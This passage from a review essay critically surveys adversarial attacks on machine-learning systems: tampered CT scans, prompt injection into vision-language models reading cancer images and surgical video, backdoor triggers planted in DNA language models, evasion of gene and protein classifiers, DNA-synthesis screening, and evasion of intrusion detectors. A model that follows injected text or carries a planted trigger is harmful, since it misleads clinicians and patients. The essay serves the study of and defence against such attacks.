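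Making the classifier more robust can't stop this kind of attack, because even an ideal radiologist would report the tumour that CT-GAN added. The hospital needs a way to detect changes made to the file after the scanner produced it, such as a digital signature.

Human review is also less useful against altered anatomy. Zhou and colleagues point out that an expert can catch an attack with invisible noise because the classifier's answer doesn't match what the image shows. As a rough comparison, radiologists reading the lung scans missed cancer in 1 of 30 readings when the tumour was still visible, as it would be after a small perturbation, and in 81 of 90 after CT-GAN had removed it. When the tumour has been removed, the classifier's wrong answer usually agrees with the doctor's, so using it as a second opinion makes the doctor more confident in the mistake.

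Evidence from outside the image can expose the forgery. A biopsy of an added tumour would find no cancer, though the patient would have had an unnecessary procedure. If a tumour has been erased, however, the doctor has less reason to order further tests. Human review works against small perturbations only if someone reads the image, so it helps little where a hospital lets software set aside apparently normal scans unread.

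### Words that a model follows

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, a doctor might give it a scan and ask for a description. The model can't reliably distinguish the doctor's request from other text in its input, including text inside the image. A prompt injection attack exploits this by adding text that the model follows as an instruction or treats as fact. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals.

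*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) reports 594 attacks on four models, using text meant to make each model overlook the cancer in a medical image. The images came from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three for each of six image types, including CT, ultrasound, endoscopy and tissue slides. The attacks raised the share of missed lesions from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus, from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core.

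The researchers placed the text in the user's request, in the image itself or in an earlier image. Text in the earlier image did less harm overall. They also tried text that a person would probably overlook because it was very small or had little contrast with its background. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, such text was about as harmful as large, clear text. Low-contrast text did less harm to the two Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of lesions instead of 69%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 33% instead of 58%. A model cannot follow text it cannot read, so better vision could make some models easier to attack with hidden text.

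Reminding the model to behave ethically reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not help the other three models. Having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer did not solve the problem either, because the second copy received the same image and could follow the same hidden instructions.

Every patient in this study had cancer, so it measured only how often the models missed disease. It is also weak evidence of how reliable the models would be in a clinic, because Reka Core missed two in five lesions without any attack.

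Text in an image can mislead a model even if it isn't an instruction and didn't come from an attacker. Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues, in *A pen mark is all you need*, studied the handwritten labels and watermarks that often accompany tissue images. When a label was false, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o relied entirely on the label instead of the tissue.

### Surgical video and newer models

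In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested a later group of models on 100 short video clips of surgery and endoscopy. The tasks included finding polyps, noticing bleeding and checking whether a surgical needle was still inside the patient. The attacks placed a false statement in the user's request or a false readout on the screen, as if another detection system had already given its answer. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

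| Model | No attack | False statement in request | False readout in first frame only | False readout throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 50% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 39% | 16% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted the attacks better than its predecessor and sometimes warned that the on-screen text didn't match the video, but it was still wrong half the time when a readout appeared throughout the clip. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so later ones may do better or worse. *When Background Matters* (2026) gives examples of GPT-5 making wrong diagnoses under a different kind of attack, but these examples don't show how often the attack works.

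The attacks also caused false alarms. On clips without bleeding, a readout that reported bleeding cut Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3%. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to describe the colour, flow, source and amount of any blood before answering, the false readout changed many of those descriptions too. They conclude that the attack disrupts the model's perception. The model may instead accept the readout and then write a description to fit it, and it isn't possible to tell from the written answers which happened.

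Relying on a false readout is a different mistake from following a hidden command. A surgeon might also trust a display that wrongly indicated no bleeding, and a useful assistant has to read the equipment settings and patient details on the screen. Telling a model to ignore all text in the video would therefore remove information it needs.

Disguising the false text as a readout from surgical equipment lowered o4-mini-high's accuracy on clips with bleeding from 80% to 50%, the same drop as with the more obvious version. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell only from 100% to 93%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that having staff watch the screen is not a sufficient safeguard. But a surgeon can catch the error without noticing the text, since the blood is still visible in the video. The danger is greatest when the surgeon has overlooked the bleeding and is relying on the model to point it out.

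## Attacks on classifiers of DNA, proteins and cells

Nobody can check a DNA or cell classifier's answer by reading its input, the way a surgeon can check a model's answer against the video. Some published attacks change numbers inside the model and never produce an altered sequence. A person who submits a sequence cannot access those numbers.

### How sequences and cells become numbers

A DNA model splits a sequence into tokens, the units it processes. Some models treat each letter as a token, while others use k-mers, pieces of a fixed length k. With k = 6, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible pieces. GATTACAGATTA, for example, becomes GATTAC and AGATTA. Changing one letter changes only one token, but inserting a G at the start moves every boundary and gives GGATTA, CAGATT and a leftover A. The model then receives entirely different tokens for nearly the same molecule.

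Byte-pair encoding starts with single letters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in the training data, until it has as many distinct tokens as the designer wants. Common strings become long tokens, while rare ones remain several short tokens. An inserted letter usually changes only the tokens near it.

The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Protein models do the same with amino acids. A gradient attack can shift an embedding by any small amount, but the result generally doesn't match any token, so it doesn't correspond to any sequence.

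Cell classifiers take measurements of gene activity as input. When a gene is active, the cell makes RNA copies of it, and single-cell RNA sequencing counts those copies. The result for each cell is a list of up to about 20,000 values, one per gene, which software usually puts on a logarithmic scale. An attacker who can edit this list can raise or lower a gene's value directly, just as they could change an entry in a network flow record.

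### GenoArmory's attacks on DNA models

Luo and colleagues attacked five genomic foundation models. DNABERT-2, GenomeOcean and two versions of Nucleotide Transformer (NT and NT2) are transformers, while HyenaDNA has a different design meant for very long sequences. The 26 datasets are for yes-or-no classification, such as predicting whether a sequence contains a promoter or whether a transcription factor (a protein that helps switch genes on or off) binds to it.

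BERT-Attack and TextFooler replace influential tokens, and PGD follows the gradient. The fourth attack, FIMBA, is the only one developed for genomics. The table gives success rates averaged over the datasets.

| Attack | DNABERT-2 | NT | NT2 | GenomeOcean | HyenaDNA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 96.2% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| TextFooler | 92.4% | 96.7% | 96.6% | 99.5% | 88.5% | 94.7% |
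| PGD | 38.3% | 38.2% | 34.4% | 36.6% | 47.9% | 39.1% |
| FIMBA | 39.9% | 37.7% | 36.5% | 41.1% | 30.4% | 37.1% |

The success rate here is the relative loss of accuracy. If a classifier gets 80% of sequences right before an attack, a success rate of 99.0% lowers its accuracy to 0.8%, and one of 39.1% lowers it to 48.7%. Random guessing on a yes-or-no task with equal numbers of each answer would get about 50%. BERT-Attack therefore makes the classifier wrong almost every time, and PGD's lower success rate can still mean that the classifier does no better than guessing.

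Success rates also varied widely between datasets. PGD's success rate against HyenaDNA was at most 25.1% on 14 datasets and at least 90.2% on the other 12, so no dataset had a rate near the mean of 47.9%. On one mouse dataset, PGD had no effect and TextFooler scored 0.7%, but BERT-Attack scored 100%, so the low scores don't mean that the model was robust.

Luo and colleagues conclude that GenomeOcean, a model built to generate DNA, is more vulnerable than models built for classification. But the five models' averages over the four attacks range only from 66.6% to 69.2%, and one generative model can't represent all generative models. Luo and colleagues also suggest that byte-pair encoding makes DNABERT-2 and NT2 more robust than NT, which uses k-mers. This is doubtful because NT2's developers say it also uses k-mers, each six letters long. Even if the two models' tokens differed, comparing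 them would not isolate the effect of the tokens, because NT has 25 times as many parameters as NT2.

FIMBA ranked last, but this is weak evidence that attacks designed for genomics are less effective. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi (2024) designed FIMBA for gene-expression data, not DNA sequences, and Luo and colleagues say that limits in its released code and original test setup may have reduced its performance.

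### Whether the edited sequences still worked

Luo and colleagues do not report testing whether the edited sequences kept their function. They used the original labels before and after each attack, so the success rates include any edits that changed the true label.

They also found that attacks often hit biologically significant regions, and took this as a sign that the models had learned meaningful features. If they are right, the success rates are harder to interpret, because edits in those regions are the most likely to change what the DNA does.

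Token replacement can make the problem worse because replacing a six-letter token can change six neighbouring letters at once, which is enough to remove much of a short protein-binding site. BERT-Attack's replacements are likely in context, but they don't necessarily preserve the function of the DNA they replace.

Laboratory tests of even a small random sample of the edited promoters would give a rough estimate of how many had kept their function.

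### Defences that worked against one attack but not another

Luo and colleagues tested three defences against BERT-Attack, TextFooler and PGD. The first was ordinary adversarial training on examples made with TextFooler. The second, FreeLB, adds small gradient-based changes during training, and the third, ADFAR, combines adversarial training with the detection of altered inputs. The table shows the average share of their original accuracy that the five models kept under attack. The last row shows the results of adversarial training with GenoAdv, a collection of examples they made with several attacks.

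| Defence | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 5.3% | 60.9% |
| Adversarial training | 1.2% | 37.1% | 75.6% |
| FreeLB | 2.0% | 33.3% | 77.0% |
| ADFAR | 7.3% | 49.8% | 69.9% |
| Training with GenoAdv | 2.5% | 37.6% | 75.2% |

Training on TextFooler examples helped a lot against TextFooler but barely helped against BERT-Attack, even though both attacks replace tokens. NT, for example, kept 42.9% of its accuracy under TextFooler after this training but only 0.2% under BERT-Attack. A developer who tested a model only against the attack used in training would greatly overestimate the protection.

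Luo and colleagues report that GenoAdv improves on TextFooler-based training by 34.71%. But averaged over all models and attacks, the share of accuracy that models keep under attack rises only from 38.0% to 38.4%. Relative gains look large when the starting values are close to zero, as they are under BERT-Attack.

Storing a model's numbers in 8 bits reduced TextFooler's success rate against DNABERT-2 from 92.4% to 19.9%, though BERT-Attack still succeeded 59.5% of the time. Against NT, 8-bit storage reduced BERT-Attack's rate only from 99.9% to 99.4%. TextFooler uses small differences in the model's scores to choose which tokens to replace, and rounding can blur those differences. Some of the apparent protection may therefore come from a less effective search, in which case an attack that tolerates rounding could remove it.

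### Protein models and changes that no sequence can carry

A variant-effect model predicts whether a mutation is harmful. In *SafeGenes*, Zhan and Moore (2025) attacked several models from the ESM family, which process proteins as strings of amino acids. They adapted the models to inherited mutations linked to cardiomyopathy and arrhythmia, two groups of heart disease.

The models first estimate how probable each amino acid is at its position. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities gives a score for the whole protein, called the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL). The prediction depends on the difference between the normal and mutated proteins:

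λ = | PLL(normal) − PLL(mutated) |

A larger λ means the mutation looks more disruptive. The model converts λ into a harmfulness rating between 0 and 1 with 2σ(λ) − 1, where σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−λ). If the normal protein scores −300 and the mutated one −302, then λ is 2 and the harmfulness rating is 0.76.

Zhan and Moore applied their FGSM attack to the embeddings, moving each value by up to 0.01. No amino acid has the altered embedding, so the result isn't a protein with a slightly different sequence. A clinic that submits a sequence to the model could not make this change. Zhan and Moore nevertheless call this an input-space attack and say that it tests nearly identical sequences.

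Their other attack, the soft prompt, adds ten artificial embeddings in front of both proteins without changing the amino acids. One version is designed to cause errors in both directions, and another only to make harmless mutations look harmful. A clinic can't submit these embeddings either, because adding them requires control of the software that runs the model.

Zhan and Moore are also inconsistent about what the soft-prompt attack changes. In one passage they describe updating the protein model along with the prompt, and in another they describe updating only the prompt. If the attack changes the protein model too, it is tampering with the classifier, not an evasion attack.

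The damage was moderate compared with most white-box attacks on medical images. FGSM lowered the AUROC for arrhythmia mutations from 0.80 to 0.78. For cardiomyopathy, the AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.62 in one analysis and from 0.78 to 0.73 in another. The soft prompt aimed at harmless mutations reduced the AUROC of some smaller models by up to 10 percentage points.

These results are useful for studying the models' internal sensitivity. Testing what a submitter could do would require real amino-acid or DNA changes. For a variant-effect model, that raises the labelling problem again, because changing a second amino acid to hide a harmful mutation creates a different protein, which someone would have to test separately.

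### Changing the activity of a few genes

FIMBA's original targets were classifiers that detect cancer in tissue samples and COVID-19 in individual lung cells from gene-expression data. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi tested five kinds of model, including random forests and transformers. For each sample, the attack does the following:

1. It ranks the genes by how much they influence the model, using an explanation method called SHAP.
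2. It finds the most similar sample among those that the model already misclassifies.
3. It moves the values of the highest-ranked genes towards the values in that sample.

The attack alters a sample to look like one of the model's ordinary mistakes. It needs the model's outputs and suitable data in which to find misclassified samples, but no gradients. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi found no single gene that did much damage when altered, and accuracy fell much faster once they changed more than about 400 genes.

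To measure how hard the attack is to detect, they treated the gene values as a signal and compared its frequencies before and after the attack. On the cancer data, the altered dataset scored about 0.9 out of 1 for similarity, compared with about 0.004 after random changes. This is weak evidence that the samples are realistic, because the frequencies depend on the order in which the file lists the genes, and any other order would describe the same tissue equally well. A biologist would care more whether genes that normally rise and fall together still do.

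In *Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, Sadria, Layton and Bader (2023) looked for a perturbation budget large enough to reduce accuracy but small enough to leave the groups of cells recognizable on a UMAP plot, a two-dimensional map that places similar cells close together. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate on 2,700 simulated cells of nine types before the attack. The FGSM and PGD attacks reduced accuracy to as little as 30%, and adversarial training raised it to almost 100%.

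Adversarial training also made the classifier more useful for biology, at least in a simulation where the researchers knew which 65 genes were important. For most cell types, standard explanation methods found more of these genes in the adversarially trained network than in the one trained normally.

### Classifiers that one gene can fool

Fievet, Broséus and colleagues (2025), in *adverSCarial*, present a set of attacks that work on many kinds of cell classifier. They usually alter a whole cluster, a group of similar cells that the classifier labels together. The package includes five types of attack:

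- The single-gene attack looks for one gene that changes the label when every cell in the cluster gets a new value for it.
- The max-change attack alters as many genes as possible without changing the label.
- Cluster-based gradient descent estimates the gradient from the classifier's scores and changes genes one at a time until the label changes.
- The random-walk attack tries random combinations of changes, then reduces the number of genes involved.
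- The brute-force attack tries every combination for a small set of genes, usually fewer than ten.

Fievet and colleagues compared five classifiers on human blood cells. The table shows the total number of successful single-gene attacks across nine cell types. "Low or high" means the new value was near the bottom or top of the gene's normal range. "Outlier" means an impossibly large positive or negative value.

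| Classifier | How it works | Low or high | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| scType | Lists of marker genes | 185 | Over 1,500 |
| CHETAH | A hierarchy of cell types | 2 | 4 |
| scAnnotatR | Support vector machines | 6 | 80 |
| scRF | A random forest | 0 | 0 |
| scMLP | A neural network | 0 | About 200,000 |

scType relies on a few marker genes, so one gene can have a lot of influence. Raising a single gene, ICAM1, made it label a cluster of B cells, a type of immune cell, as endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. The neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, so a huge value in almost any gene can overwhelm the rest. Removing impossible values before classification would stop those attacks. The random forest mostly asks whether a value is above or below a threshold, so making a high value even higher has no further effect.

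These counts are lower limits because of how the search works. To save time, it changes about 1% of the genes at a time and examines a group more closely only if the label changes. Two genes with opposite effects in the same group could cancel out, and the search would miss both.

Attacks that changed each gene's value less had to change more genes. The gradient attack has one setting for multiplying a gene's value and another for adding to it. With both at 0.5, a value of 2 becomes 3.5 or 0.5. At this strength, the attack changed between 10 and 28 genes to fool scAnnotatR on one cluster from each of four datasets, but between 151 and 2,121 to fool scMLP on the same clusters. With both settings at 10, it needed to change only 3 to 65 genes to fool scMLP, but a person inspecting the data would be more likely to notice these larger changes.

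This attack could also fool the random forest. On one cluster of blood cells, the attack tested 374 genes and changed 290 of them before the forest gave a different label. But on other data, even stronger changes had little effect on the forest's performance.

The max-change attack exposes the opposite weakness, a label that stays the same when most of the input changes. On one cluster of B cells, the attack raised the values of all but 27 genes to near the top of their normal range, and scType still labeled the cells as B cells. Because the label did not change, the altered cells are not adversarial examples. But their values no longer resembled those of B cells, so scType should probably not have assigned a type. A processing error that distorts most genes but spares the markers could cause the same problem without an attacker.

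### Poisoned training data

The attacks so far change an input or the model's internal numbers. *Poisoning the Genome* (Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) instead tested poisoning on models that continue a DNA sequence by predicting what comes next, and on a classifier of mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer.

| Scenario | Poisoned data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
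| Training a small Evo 2 model from scratch | Up to about 1% of training samples | All three triggers worked |
| Training a GENERator model from scratch | Up to 2% of training samples | Two triggers worked and one failed |
| Adapting a large Evo 2 model | 1,720 of 50,000 samples | The trigger worked in 76.0% of attempts |
| Training a BRCA1 classifier | 1,736 of 3,644 labels | AUROC in the targeted region fell from 0.849 to 0.415 |

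In the first three scenarios, the researchers inserted a short trigger into real DNA and replaced the DNA after it with a meaningless repeating sequence, aiming to make the model generate the same repeats after the trigger. One trigger contained the TATA box, a pattern found in many promoters. Another was a binding site for CTCF, a protein that helps organize DNA in the cell, and the third was an artificial sequence absent from the training data.

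The small Evo 2 model learned all three triggers. When a prompt of real DNA ended with one of them, the fully poisoned model wrote the planted nonsense in all 50 tests of that trigger. On DNA without a trigger, it performed about as well as an unpoisoned model, so an ordinary quality test would probably miss the backdoor.

The TATA trigger failed in GENERator because the model splits DNA into six-letter tokens, and the trigger ended with ATATAT, the third most common token in the training data. The model was trained on about 31 million ordinary examples of what follows ATATAT and only about 27,000 poisoned ones, roughly one for every 1,150. The triggers that worked ended in much rarer tokens. A trigger that is rare as a whole can therefore still fail if its last token is common and the model relies mainly on that token.

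The backdoors could also respond to sequences close to the trigger. With one letter changed, the CTCF trigger still worked in 40% of tests on Evo 2 and 54% on GENERator. Natural variation between people could therefore set off a backdoor without any action by the attacker.

Poisoning the data used to adapt an existing model took fewer samples. With 860 poisoned samples out of 50,000, the large Evo 2 model wrote the planted sequence in 11.8% of attempts, and with 1,720 it did so in 76.0%. It never wrote the sequence in tests on unrelated DNA without the trigger. Organizations usually adapt a public model instead of training their own, so this may be the more practical attack.

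All three backdoors change the DNA a model generates. Koilakos and colleagues did not test whether a classifier built on a backdoored model would also give wrong labels.

The BRCA1 experiment did target a classifier, but it used no trigger. The researchers reversed labels in one region of the gene, so the classifier learned to treat harmful mutations as harmless and vice versa. The AUROC fell to 0.415 only when they reversed every label in that region, which was 47.6% of all training labels. Reversing 10% of the region's labels lowered it just from 0.849 to 0.826, and reversing 40% lowered it to 0.793. Comparing the labels with the original published measurements, or testing each region of the gene separately, could expose the larger attack.

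The 1% threshold for training from scratch comes from experiments in which Koilakos and colleagues placed more of the poisoned samples near the end of training, when the model had less time to forget them. They acknowledge that an even spread might require more. In a collection of 1.3 trillion letters, 1% would be 13 billion letters, a very large amount to contribute unnoticed. They cite research on ordinary language models suggesting that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. If the same is true of DNA models, an attacker would need far less, but the experiments by Koilakos and colleagues don't show whether it is.

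### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

DNA-synthesis screening has a clearer adversary than the other biological cases, because someone who wants a dangerous sequence has an obvious reason to evade the screen.

Many DNA suppliers use software to check whether an order resembles DNA from a dangerous virus or bacterium, or DNA that encodes a toxin. The software flags orders for an employee to review, and the final decision also depends on who the customer is and what the DNA is for.

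Screening tools rely heavily on comparing orders with known sequences, on the assumption that similar sequences tend to have similar functions. But proteins with different sequences can sometimes do the same job, so a tool may miss a dangerous protein whose sequence isn't similar enough to any in its database. Making the tool flag weaker matches would catch more of these proteins but also send more harmless orders to reviewers.

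Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested this weakness in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science*. They used AI to redesign proteins of concern and found that some screening tools did not reliably flag the new versions. They then worked with the tools' developers on updates, after which the tools flagged an average of about 97% of the designs that computer analysis rated most likely to keep the original protein's function.

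The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organization, controls access to the sensitive data. Researchers have to apply, and IBBIS reviews who they are and why they need it. The most hazardous information has tighter restrictions.

Wittmann and colleagues did not make the redesigned proteins or test whether they worked. They relied on computational predictions, such as how closely a design's shape would match the original's. A protein can have nearly the right shape and still not function, so some of the designs that escaped detection may have been harmless. The 97% figure depends on the same predictions, because they determined which designs counted as most likely to work.

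An attacker would face the same uncertainty. GenoArmory could count an attack as successful even if the altered promoter no longer works, but a nonfunctional toxin would be useless to someone trying to cause harm. The study shows that the screening software had a gap, but it does not show how many of the designs that passed would have been dangerous.

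## Attacks on network intrusion detectors

Many studies of intrusion detectors never run their altered attack traffic against a target, even though this is much easier than testing a redesigned toxin. Some change only the features that the detector receives, while others build new packets but don't send them.

### From packet to alert

A detector that works from flow records turns traffic into an alert in several steps. The table shows what an outside attacker can influence at each step. It draws on *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026), which sorts common flow features by whether such an attacker can change them.

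| Step | What happens | What an outsider can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Packets | Machines exchange packets | The timing, number and size of the packets they send |
| Flow record | Software groups packets into flows and adds them up | Directly, the flow's duration and the packets and bytes sent. Indirectly, overall totals and rates |
| Features | Software selects some entries and rescales them | Nothing, except through the packets |
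| Label | The model labels the flow | Nothing, except through the packets |
| Alert | Security staff receive a warning | Usually nothing, and the outsider rarely sees it |

Debicha and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot change the protocol, either port number, or the packets and bytes that the other machine sends back. This assumption suits an attacker who controls only one end of the connection, but it is too strict when an infected machine reports to the intruder's own server, because the intruder then controls the replies too. Even an attacker at one end can affect the replies, for example by requesting a larger file, and can usually choose the source port.

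Changing a packet can affect the detector's classification only if it changes the model's input. An attacker might enlarge one packet to raise the flow's maximum packet length, but the detector may not use that feature. If the software caps extreme values, raising a value that is already above the cap also has no effect. Experiments that edit the features directly skip feature selection and capping, so they measure a weakness in the model that an intruder may not be able to exploit.

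### Language models and decision trees

Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, compared two detectors, XGBoost and RoBERTa, on the UNSW-NB15 dataset. XGBoost builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. RoBERTa is a language model, so they wrote out the names and values of each flow's 29 features as text and fine-tuned the model to label each flow from that text.

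Their evasion attack moved each malicious record part of the way towards the average benign record:

x′ = (1 − s) · x + s · μ

Here x is the malicious record, μ is the average benign record and s is the fraction of the distance from x to μ that the attack moves the record. If an attack flow lasts 10 seconds and the average benign flow lasts 2, then s = 0.25 shortens the attack flow to 8 seconds. The attack changed 23 features and left six unchanged, including the protocol. It also kept packet counts as whole numbers and prevented negative values. The attacker needs to know what benign traffic looks like on average, but nothing about the model.

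The table shows the share of malicious flows that each detector caught, calculated from the published F1 scores and false-alarm rates. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms into one score from 0 to 1.

| Fraction moved (s) | XGBoost | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 94.8% | 96.8% |
| 0.2 | 45.1% | 94.5% |
| 0.4 | 69.9% | 80.6% |
| 0.7 | 49.0% | 86.7% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

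XGBoost missed more than half of the attacks at s = 0.2 but caught more of them at s = 0.4, so moving attacks closer to benign traffic doesn't always help the attacker. Atif and Ali suggest that the altered records cross the thresholds of different trees at different points. RoBERTa did much better while still raising false alarms on only 0.8% of the unaltered benign flows.

The last row casts some doubt on RoBERTa's apparent strength. At s = 1, all 23 changed features have exactly the values of the average benign flow, yet RoBERTa still classified every such flow as an attack. Atif and Ali draw no conclusion from this row, because it amounts to one decision repeated 15,000 times. But RoBERTa may be reacting to the unnatural combinations of values that averaging creates rather than to signs of an attack. Real attack traffic might not contain such combinations.

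The researchers also trained RoBERTa only once, so another run might give different results. XGBoost processed about 5,800 times as many flows per second as RoBERTa, a large advantage on a busy network.

### A random forest that collapsed

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) examines why some designs fail more suddenly than others. It uses ACI-IoT-2023, a collection of 1.23 million flows from a network of internet-connected devices. Each detector classifies each flow as benign or as one of 11 types of attack. The table shows accuracy, with the budget ε measured in standard deviations of each feature.

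| Evasion attack | "CNN" | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

Raj and colleagues call the random forest a "false champion" because it had the highest accuracy before the attack and the lowest after the smallest change. They attribute this to the forest's thresholds, since a tiny change can push a value across a threshold and send the flow down a different branch. They recommend convolutional networks for detectors that face adversaries.

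The experiment doesn't support that recommendation, because the model labeled a CNN has no convolutional layers. It has six fully connected layers, in which each unit receives the outputs of every unit in the previous layer. The LSTM, a design meant for sequences, received each flow as a single step, so it had no sequence to learn from.

The features may also explain much of the forest's collapse. They included each flow's time and an identifier. If the people who recorded the dataset ran each attack at a particular time, a forest could learn the schedule instead of the attack. If the recording times had a standard deviation of one day, a budget of 0.01 would move a flow by about 14 minutes, possibly into the time slot of another attack. Retraining the forest without the time and identifier would test this explanation.

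Raj and colleagues had no gradients for the forest, so they attacked it with examples made for the "CNN". The forest failed on these examples, which is impressive if they transferred something specific from one model to the other. But the researchers also rate the forest as unsuitable for data shifted by random noise or by a new mix of attacks, so it may be fragile under almost any small change.

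They also conclude that detection of reconnaissance, in which an attacker scans a network for weaknesses, is especially hard to protect from evasion. Part of the evidence is a score that they call CLEVER, after an established estimate of the smallest change that can fool a model. Their formula averages the distances between flows of the same class and never uses the model, so it can't measure how easy the model is to fool. They concede that all their altered records would correspond to broken packets.

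### Poisoned examples and a control with random noise

In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested a newer kind of detector, the tabular foundation model, which is already trained on many tables. Users can classify new rows without retraining it, by giving it those rows together with a set of labelled rows, called the context. Anyone who can alter the context can change the model's answers without modifying the model itself.

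The researchers tested two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, with 2,000 rows of context. To plant a backdoor, they set some features in a few of these rows to 10 standard deviations above average and labelled the rows benign. They then put the same values into malicious test rows and measured how often the model classified them as benign. With 10 poisoned rows, this success rate on the CIC-IDS2017 dataset was 95.9% for TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% for TabICL. With 40, it was 100% for both. Even with 400 poisoned rows, both models classified more than 99.8% of ordinary test rows correctly, so a routine accuracy check would not reveal the backdoor.

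Nassiri and colleagues trained XGBoost on clean rows, so the attack's 0% success rate against it in the same test is not evidence that XGBoost resists backdoors. They cite earlier work in which Pleiter and colleagues planted strong backdoors in XGBoost through its training data.

An intruder would need write access to the detector's labelled data, which is among the less likely of the five powers that Apruzzese and colleagues describe. The intruder would also need to send traffic whose features reach the trigger values. A simple range check might catch a value as extreme as ten standard deviations.

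Weaker forms of tampering did less damage. When the researchers relabelled malicious rows as benign, changing up to 20% of the context, TabPFN-2.5's accuracy on CIC-IDS2017 stayed at 98.9%, while TabICL's fell to 88.2%. Accuracy hardly changed when they could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows went into the context. They chose rows close to the opposite class, and another selection method might do more harm.

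For their evasion test, Nassiri and colleagues trained a surrogate on each model's output probabilities and ran a version of PGD against it. They let every feature change and enforced no relations between features, so the altered rows may not match any possible traffic. As a control, they added random noise with the same budget. On N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from household devices, the attack changed 64.7% of XGBoost's correct answers at a budget of half a standard deviation, while noise changed 26.1%, so the direction of the perturbation mattered a great deal.

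For TabICL on CIC-IDS2017, the attack beat noise by 35.1 percentage points at a budget of 0.05, but by only 0.6 points at 0.5. At the larger budget, almost any change of that size worked as well as the optimized one. Without the noise control, this general fragility would have looked like a successful attack.

### Building traffic packet by packet

Other researchers alter the traffic itself, which in turn changes the features. Han and colleagues published an early attack of this kind in 2021, which changed the timing of malicious packets and inserted extra ones among them. FENCE similarly adds connections to recorded botnet traffic, but it computes the resulting features without sending the traffic.

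*PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The program modifies a malicious flow one packet at a time. It can pad the packet's header or contents, change the time gap before the packet, and add header flags, markers that tell the receiver how to treat the packet. After each packet, the software recalculates the flow's features. The reward rises when the detector gets closer to labelling the flow "benign" and falls when the traffic rate or the amount of padding strays from the original.

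Because the features come from a list of packets, they are consistent with one another, and the program learns to handle side effects.

You and colleagues tested PLAA with five kinds of attack traffic on two neural network detectors and four simpler ones, including a random forest. The evasion rate is the share of malicious flows that a detector originally caught but labelled benign after the changes. The table gives the mean over all six detectors, and the last column shows how far the traffic rate moved from the original, averaged for each detector.

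| Attack traffic | Dataset | Mean evasion rate | Change in traffic rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow denial of service | CIC-IDS2017 | 91.0% | 33–63% |
| Password guessing | CIC-IDS2017 | 93.5% | 40–76% |
| Network probes | NSL-KDD | 92.1% | 27–39% |
| "Generic" attacks | CIC-UNSW-NB15 | 93.3% | 14–39% |
| Fuzzing (random requests) | CIC-UNSW-NB15 | 94.0% | 5–28% |

The overall mean evasion rate was 92.78%. The random forest was the hardest detector to evade, at 90.1%, and a neural network combining convolutional and LSTM layers was the easiest, at 95.8%. This reverses the ranking that Raj and colleagues found, so neither study is a good basis for choosing a detector by its design. How an attacker is allowed to change the input seems to matter at least as much as the detector's design.

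To keep the altered attacks working, You and colleagues listed what each kind of attack needs. Password guessing, for example, needs a high rate and fixed content. They kept the original contents of each packet, added only padding, and measured how much the lengths, timing and rate changed. They didn't run the altered attacks against a target.

The changes in rate matter more for some attacks than for others. A password-guessing program that runs at a quarter of its original speed still guesses passwords but takes four times as long. A slow denial-of-service attack ties up a server with incomplete requests and depends on a low rate, which padding raises. You and colleagues acknowledge this conflict. They left out fast denial-of-service attacks, which depend most on speed, arguing that these don't need to evade detection.

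The receiving program might not tolerate the padding either. Added flags are also risky because one of them signals the other machine to drop the connection at once. The published reward has no term for flags, although the text describes one. A test against a real server would show whether the connection stays open.

PLAA also depends heavily on feedback. You and colleagues say that their attacker knows neither the features nor the model, but assume the attacker can query the detector. In their method, however, the program receives the flow's features and the detector's probabilities after every packet, and training took about 4,000 rounds. In practice, an intruder would need a private copy of the detector.

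### The case that evasion remains impractical

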